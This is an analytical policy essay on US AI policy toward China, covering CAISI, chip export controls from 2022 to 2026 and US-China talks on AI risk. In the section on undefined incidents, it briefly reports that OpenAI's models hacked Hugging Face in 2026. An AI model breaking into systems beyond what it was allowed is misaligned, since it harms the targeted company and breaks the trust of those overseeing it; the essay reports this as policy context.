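Observers disagreed from the start about what the change from AISI to CAISI meant. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged in June 2025 that the office's main role would stay "more or less the same", because it would still test models, write guidance and work with companies through voluntary agreements. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

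FedScoop was largely right about the testing. CAISI kept looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, worked with Britain, and signed up more American companies. Carvao was right that the priorities had changed, since AISI's job had not included tracking foreign competitors or resisting other countries' rules. Public accountability did decline, but mostly a year after the renaming, when the NSA gained its new role and officials restricted what CAISI could publish.

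Trump's role in the new attention to China is harder to judge. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so Biden's AISI never had to decide what to do about a Chinese model that spread so widely. Khanna's letter suggests that a Democratic administration would have faced pressure to test such models too. That administration might not have used the results to advertise American dominance, or asked a testing office to campaign against foreign regulation.

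Rivalry also cannot explain why the White House removed Burns. A government concerned only with beating China would have had good reason to keep an expert from the company that had just built the AI model most capable of hacking, despite its quarrel with that company.

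## Chip export controls as a record of conduct

Unlike calling AI a race, refusing to sell China advanced chips means giving up billions of dollars and risking retaliation. The Biden administration issued four major chip rules in 27 months, each stricter than the last. The Trump administration tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again, and officials defended both the tightening and the loosening as ways to keep America ahead.

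### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods that companies need a licence to send to certain destinations. How much this restricts trade depends on how officials review applications. They reject almost all applications under a presumption of denial, grant almost all under a presumption of approval, and can decide either way under case-by-case review.

The bureau decides which chips to control mainly by a score, known since 2023 as total processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so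 it scores about 15,800.

Officials can also use the Entity List to restrict named organisations, regardless of the chips' score. Because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, the controls depend heavily on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which can extend them to goods made abroad.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Biden's first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It covered chips that had a processing-performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. By default, the bureau would deny licences to export these chips to China. The rule also restricted chipmaking machines, required licences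 for Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips, and widened the foreign-product restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

The bureau justified the 2022 rule by citing China's use of computing for nuclear weapons, missiles, military decisions and surveillance. It mentioned that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, but based its legal case on military and human rights dangers. Sullivan had made a broader case three weeks earlier, when he called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* agrees with Sullivan's reading and argues that the controls were always more about AI than about semiconductors.

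Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the A100 and H100 but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could legally buy them for about a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. This stopped buyers from getting round the rule with large numbers of small, efficient chips. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Sellers of some weaker chips to China had to notify the government and wait 25 days for any objection.

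In the same rule, the bureau extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. It presumed approval for most of these countries but denial for any buyer whose headquarters or parent company was in China. It also asked the public how to deal with Chinese customers who rented computing power over the internet instead of buying chips.

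Nvidia then produced the H20, which scores about 2,370 and has a density of about 2.9. Both figures are just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 at which the chip would have entered the notification band. Its memory, however, is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to running trained models. Biden's officials left it uncontrolled. Even at its strictest, Biden's policy aimed to restrict the most capable chips while preserving commercial trade, and American companies repeatedly designed products to stay within the limits.

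### Memory, machines and listed companies in December 2024

The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), concerned China's ability to make its own chips. It took effect on 2 December and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and more chipmaking tools, including some that foreign companies made with American technology. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

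The bureau said it wanted to counter China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry, which it argued would help China achieve a world-class military by 2049. The official reason was still military, but making China less able to produce advanced chips at all is very close to what Sullivan had proposed.

All these rules were "interim final", meaning that they took effect before the bureau had answered public comments. Securitization theory predicts exceptional procedures, but the speed of these rules is weak evidence of securitization. When companies complained in 2023, the bureau replied that it had issued most of its rules this way before a reform programme of the 2010s, and that the 2018 export control law allowed it. The rules' reach into foreign factories is stronger evidence, though Trump's first administration had already used similar powers against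 Huawei.

### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration released a global export rule, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Adversaries, including China, remained effectively barred. Most other countries, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, were in a middle tier with limits on how much computing power they could import.

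Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined performance score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). H20s did not count toward this limit. A country could double its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington, and a company that met security and human rights conditions could import chips outside its country's limit. Small orders were also exempt, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed one buyer to receive chips scoring up to 26.9 million a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

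American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the 18 allies and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, though no model at the time reached the threshold.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as a compromise between three aims: controlling the technology, promoting American exports and using access as leverage. The administration had already used access as leverage in the United Arab Emirates, where the company G42 got Nvidia chips after it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Biden's officials thus accepted that selling chips could bind a country to the United States, but they applied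 this idea to countries that were choosing between America and China, not to China itself.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, arguing that it would send customers to Huawei. The administration answered that Huawei could not yet export many advanced chips. Winter-Levy also found Republican support for the rule's approach, including from Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

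### Trump's reversals of 2025

Trump's officials first went further than Biden had. On 9 April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that China would use the chips in a supercomputer. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, so it covered the strengths that Biden's score had missed. Nvidia announced the decision on 15 April and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, so the effort to hold China back came at a real cost to an American company.

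A month later the department dropped Biden's global limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), dated 13 May, said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The department promised to share AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. On the same day it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

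The announcement told officials not to enforce the diffusion rule, so in practice its limits no longer applied, and nothing had replaced them. The department did not formally repeal the rule for 18 months. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), still contained one of the rule's provisions in August 2026.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally awkward because the 2018 export control law prohibits fees for licence applications and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials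 expected the payments but had not published any regulation requiring them.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July, although it sold about $650 million worth elsewhere. That figure is weak evidence about Chinese demand, because the US licence requirement was in force for the whole quarter. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter is better evidence, since it also assumed no H20 sales to China even though the US government had by then agreed to allow them.

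### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. He said the policy would protect national security, support American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and its upcoming Rubin chips would remain off limits.

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, with more than six times its processing score. It has the same score as the H100 and faster memory than either chip. Under Biden's rules, officials would have reviewed applications to export it to China with a presumption of denial.

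The Commerce Department put the decision into a regulation in January 2026. It introduced case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller had to show that exports would not cause shortages in the United States, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and check what the buyers would do with them. For each product, the seller could send China no more than half as much computing power as it sold to American customers. Trump also imposed a 25 percent import tariff on such chips. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing before they went to China, so the government could collect its share through the tariff without formally charging for a licence.

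The following table shows how the rules treated sales of five Nvidia chips to China. The scores come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Approximate score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
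| H20 | 2,400 | Not yet on sale | No licence needed until April 2025 | Licences available since summer 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Not yet on sale | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Not yet on sale | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The H200 needed a licence both before and after January 2026. The legal tool and its target stayed the same from Biden to Trump, but the strictness of the controls changed. Trump's new policy resembled the older approach that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, in which the United States sold China good chips and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead.

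### The rule of 16 November 2026

The administration tightened the controls again as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The new rule restricts exports to data centres, wherever they are, that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that those five countries would pass chips on, and that it gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licences.

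The rule was mainly meant to address the rental problem that Biden's officials had raised in 2023. A Chinese developer could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them in Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that these rentals had no customer caps, even for Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies did not publish how much China used. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that the department's delay in replacing the diffusion rule had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The November rule repealed the diffusion rule but restored some of its control over third countries.

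The restrictions exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the department considered less dangerous. That exemption could matter a great deal because Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers, are also among its largest retail and social media companies. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, noted that the rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need further safeguards.

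Several pressures coincided that month. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department is responsible for export controls, but it said in a statement relayed by Reuters that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also described divisions over chip sales and said that officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

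### Denial and dependence

These changes reflect two theories of how to beat China. According to the denial theory, computing power limits how far and how fast a country can develop AI, so China will stay behind if it can't get American chips. Biden's Commerce Department and Sullivan acted on this view. Pottinger and Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported it in January 2025, as did the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so it was not only a Democratic position.

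Under the dependence theory, Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, so Huawei will lose customers and income and the United States will keep influence over China's AI industry. Huang, Trump's adviser David Sacks and Lutnick all argued for this view. In July 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

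The White House had already made a similar case for selling to other countries. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an order Trump signed that same month, said the world should adopt American AI to "secure our continued technological dominance". That argument concerned countries that China might win over, and Lutnick and Huang extended it to China itself.

Both theories assume that the United States must win and that China is the opponent. They disagree about how Chinese companies respond to shortages. Denial works if shortages mainly slow these companies down, but selling may be safer if shortages mainly push them to build good substitutes. A policy could also combine the two. In 2023 Biden's bureau asked for designs for chips that would work in small groups but could not be linked in the numbers needed to train the most powerful models.

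### What the compute gap shows

The evidence on Chinese hardware mostly supports denying China advanced chips. *Huawei Horinger*, an estimate updated on 6 November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates that the site's Ascend 910B and 910C chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, use 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. In a companion analysis, Epoch put Horinger's current capacity at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

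These are estimates from satellite images, company statements and a model of the site's cooling equipment, and one site does not show China's total. An H100-equivalent also compares only peak processing speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. By that measure an H20 is worth about 15 percent of an H100, which understates its usefulness for running models, where its fast memory helps. But even if the figures were off by several times, Horinger would still be far behind Colossus 2.

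Another Epoch AI analysis examined what limits Huawei's output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and would produce roughly 100 times as much in 2028, so Huawei's output would grow faster than Nvidia's but remain far smaller.

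This gap suggests that the December 2024 controls on memory and chipmaking tools targeted a real weakness. Chinese chipmakers were already behind before 2022, however, so the gap does not show how much of it the controls caused.

Chip sales on the scale the H200 decision made possible could quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s would equal about 37 data centres the size of Horinger. The number China would actually receive depended on American licences, Nvidia's supply and Beijing's willingness to allow imports.

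Denial looks less successful when measured by AI models instead of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in the spring that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. China did not fully catch up, but CAISI's 2026 tests put DeepSeek's best model only about eight months behind. A very large gap in chip production can therefore coexist with a modest gap in models. Chinese developers had access to smuggled chips, rented chips, H20s and stocks bought before the controls, so their success does not show that computing power is unimportant. The difference in computing power may matter more for how many people and businesses can use AI at once than for how good the best model is.

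The dependence theory is right about which chips Chinese developers prefer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that software for Chinese chips was buggy, unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, but to use Chinese chips at extra cost when they had to. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. A Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs went further and said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Epoch's figures make that hard to believe for total supply, though it may be true for particular uses.

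The theory is much weaker on what sales would do to Huawei. American chips can take Huawei's customers only if Huawei has chips it would otherwise have sold them. But in 2026 Huawei's main problem was a memory shortage, and Chinese demand far exceeded what it could make. H200s would therefore mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. This could change by 2028, when Epoch expects chip performance to start limiting Huawei more than memory supply does.

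Making China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing's cooperation. Chinese officials had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before Biden's controls, according to the bureau's own 2024 rule, and their treatment of the H20 suggests that they saw the danger in the dependence Lutnick found attractive. They can let companies buy American chips while the country is short of computing power, then push those companies back to Huawei later. The evidence so far supports denial better than dependence as a theory about hardware, although denial has done less for America's lead in models than its supporters hoped.

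### Chips as bargaining material

Trump's officials chose between the theories partly on trade grounds. In July 2025, Bessent described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in that spring's trade talks with China. Lutnick said the government had included the chip's return to the Chinese market in a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had restricted. On this account, the administration imposed a control for security reasons and gave it up three months later in exchange for an industrial material.

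In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which closed a common way around the controls. About a month later, as part of a trade truce, the administration agreed to suspend that rule for a year while China suspended new limits on rare earths. The suspension weakened enforcement of the chip controls, although the rule was not specifically about chips.

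The November 2026 rule may have been a bargaining move in the other direction. Reuters observed that Trump often threatens or takes action against Chinese technology before he meets Xi. But the Megaspeed scandal and the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick explain the timing at least as well, and a 132-page rule must have been in preparation before either the scandal or the trip dominated the news. The same officials might have issued it even without a planned meeting.

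The payments are harder to reconcile with either theory. A 25 percent share of the revenue is a poor reason to sell China American chips that would help it overtake the United States. If the sales would instead make China dependent, Washington should want the chips to be cheap and should not ask for rare earths in return. A government could believe that sales were mildly useful and still try to make money from them, but officials publicly described the rivalry as much more urgent than that. Rivalry with China gave Trump's officials a respectable argument for each decision, but trade and revenue often did more to determine which argument they used.

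## Talks with Beijing on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

While Biden and Trump were restricting chip sales to China, both also had officials discuss AI's dangers with the Chinese government. These talks fit rivalry framing less well than anything else in the two administrations' records, because in them the United States treats China as a government whose help it needs. They have produced little. Biden's led to one formal meeting and a short statement on nuclear weapons. By late November 2026, Trump's had led to a dialogue, a planned channel for warnings, and a promise about military AI that is known only from one American official's account.

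### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. Their governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. Before the meeting, Biden's officials said they would not negotiate over export controls.

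Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* that both sides called the Geneva meeting "constructive". In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the two governments issued no joint statement and agreed on no project or rules. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

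Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their readouts. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement.

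The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and other systems that would inform that decision. The Lima statement also provides no way to check compliance. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines both can accept.

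These contacts did not soften Biden's policy on chips. His Commerce Department issued its rule on memory and chipmaking tools 16 days after the Lima meeting. Brookings had observed before the 2024 election that Biden was talking to China about AI safety while greatly tightening export controls.

### The lapse in 2025

There is no public record of a second round of the Geneva talks, either in Biden's last eight months or in Trump's first year back. The evidence that the channel lapsed is indirect. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of official AI talks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. He probably would not have done so if they were still going on. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the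 results up to spring 2025 as "modest".

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but they concentrated on trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a deal on fentanyl ingredients, critical minerals and access to China's market. Unofficial contacts continued, and a dialogue between American and Chinese experts ended on the day the presidents met. In the resulting consensus document, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), the experts agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone".

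Brookings had doubted that official talks would continue "uninterrupted" if Trump won. They were interrupted, but his election cannot fully explain why, because eight months had already passed without a second round when he took office.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, a few weeks after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Trump was right to discuss AI there. American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably be able to do the same soon. People could misuse a model built in either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. AI Safety in China reported that the official Chinese newspaper People's Daily listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries shared.

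Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, in a White House memo mentioned in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

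Bessent described a narrower purpose for the talks. Semafor reported that he told CNBC they would cover ways of keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors". In the same interview he called both countries "AI superpowers" but America "the undisputed leader". He presented terrorists and criminals as a shared threat to both governments, but did not suggest that the competition between the two countries was itself dangerous.

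Semafor found that opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party, and that even supporters were wary of trusting China. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that later meetings would deal with managing tensions and limiting risks.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry may have meant the first under the arrangement made in Beijing, since Chinese officials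 had already taken part in talks in Geneva.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected global control of AI. On the morning of 24 September, he posted that he and Xi would discuss AI but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi did not call for any particular rule, so he did not directly contradict Trump's account of China's position, but his statement makes that account look doubtful.

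The two governments then announced the same two measures under different names. The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as saying the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits". They would hold the next exchange by November and open a channel for "SI incidents". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" for the technology.

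Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". It did not mention any agreement to change the name, and Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference probably has little effect on what officials will discuss, but it shows that Chinese state media did not always reflect the White House's account of what China had accepted.

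CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. Kratsios was quick to limit expectations, writing in a post quoted by Stan that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

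This is hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to leave AI where it was. In September, according to The Straits Times, Trump had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But an exchange of testing methods would not require any company to test a model, so Bessent could pursue one without adding a rule at home. The two men may have disagreed less about policy than about how to describe it, since Bessent was preparing a negotiation while Trump was reassuring companies and voters that he would not slow AI down.

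Trump met Xi for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after new American chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as friendly despite the dispute over chips. In his speech to the summit, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was still a change from eight weeks earlier, when he had wanted no guardrails beyond the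 Justice Department.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

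The version covering any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the version covering only major operations would allow a commander to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. A human could also be "involved" in a decision without having the time or information to change it. The broader version would be a notable commitment for an administration that had quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons.

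China's official account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributes this view to Xi, not to an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military AI. A promise about military decisions would be consistent with Xi's principle. But without a matching Chinese statement, the Shenzhen commitment is weaker than the 2024 nuclear commitment, which both governments published. The leaders may have agreed in conversation without settling on a text, or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark as a more definite commitment.

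### What the governments have not specified

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Stan and Berkowitz both noted this in September, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kind of notice the two sides would give each other. In November Bessent said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

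The definition of an incident matters because the two governments might disagree about which events to report. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in the summer of 2026. The White House might regard such an event as a matter for two companies and the American police, while Beijing might want to know at once in case the same models could attack Chinese networks. A warning would also reveal weaknesses in the sender's technology, so each government has a reason to define incidents narrowly or delay reporting them.

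The exchange on testing is equally vague. Chinese and American officials could compare general procedures, or they could share the questions and results that show which models are dangerous. Sharing questions and results would be more useful, but it would also reveal to each country what its rival's models can do. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange on cyberattacks, weapons and reliability that excludes export controls and access to American models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* stresses that each country needs institutions able to evaluate models and to speak with authority. In November the American testing centre, short of staff and leadership, was poorly placed to do this.

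It is also unclear whether the round due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The commitments of 2024 and 2026

| Point | Under Biden, 2024 | Under Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | One round in Geneva, with no known sequel | Talks in New York in September; another round due in November |
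| Incident warnings | None announced | Channel agreed; incidents and staffing undefined |
| Human control of weapons | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decision or "major" operations, depending on Bessent's wording |
| Chinese confirmation of that commitment | Yes | Only a general statement on human control |
| Testing of models | Officials discussed approaches to AI safety | Bessent expects an exchange of practice before release |
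| Limits on developing AI | None | None |
| Means of checking compliance | None | None |
| Lead officials | White House, State Department and Chinese Foreign Ministry | US Treasury and the vice-premier responsible for the economy |
| Wider international rules | Both countries backed UN resolutions on AI | US opposes global rules |

The 2026 commitments cover more subjects, and the incident channel has no counterpart in 2024. If the channel works, it would be the most practical result of either president's talks. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower but firmer, because it specifies one kind of decision and both governments published it. Trump has not publicly withdrawn that statement, so the Shenzhen promise may extend it to conventional forces.

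The change in lead officials suggests that AI became part of a broader effort to steady relations. Bessent and He also handle trade, and the two governments announced the AI measures alongside tariff and investment talks. The dialogue therefore has powerful sponsors, but the next trade dispute could disrupt it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, though BigGo Finance reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

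### Shared danger or managed rivalry

The evidence that shared-threat framing returned in 2026 comes mainly from statements by Bessent and Xi. Both spoke of risks that the two countries had reason to manage together, and an incident channel makes sense only if each government thinks the other's AI accidents could hurt it. Tsinghua CISS sees signs of convergence, citing leaders of frontier AI labs in both countries who have begun to speak more openly about the dangers of advanced AI.

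Xi's words don't necessarily reflect a shared fear. Roytburg notes that they let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while it promoted its own international AI organization, which China had launched in July with 29 countries. Xi also wanted the United States to loosen its chip controls, and he could argue for that more easily as a partner in managing a common danger than as an opponent.

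American officials kept returning to competition even when they defended the talks. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In his account, China is both a partner in preventing accidents and a source of the threat. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI in global competition made aggressive joint action very difficult.

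Cold War hotlines are a useful comparison because they also combined rivalry and cooperation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, so Washington and Moscow opened a direct teleprinter link in 1963. They went on competing, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew several times over in the next two decades. Trump and Xi have also borrowed some Cold War vocabulary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported after the Beijing summit that they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". During the Cold War, strategic stability usually meant a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first.

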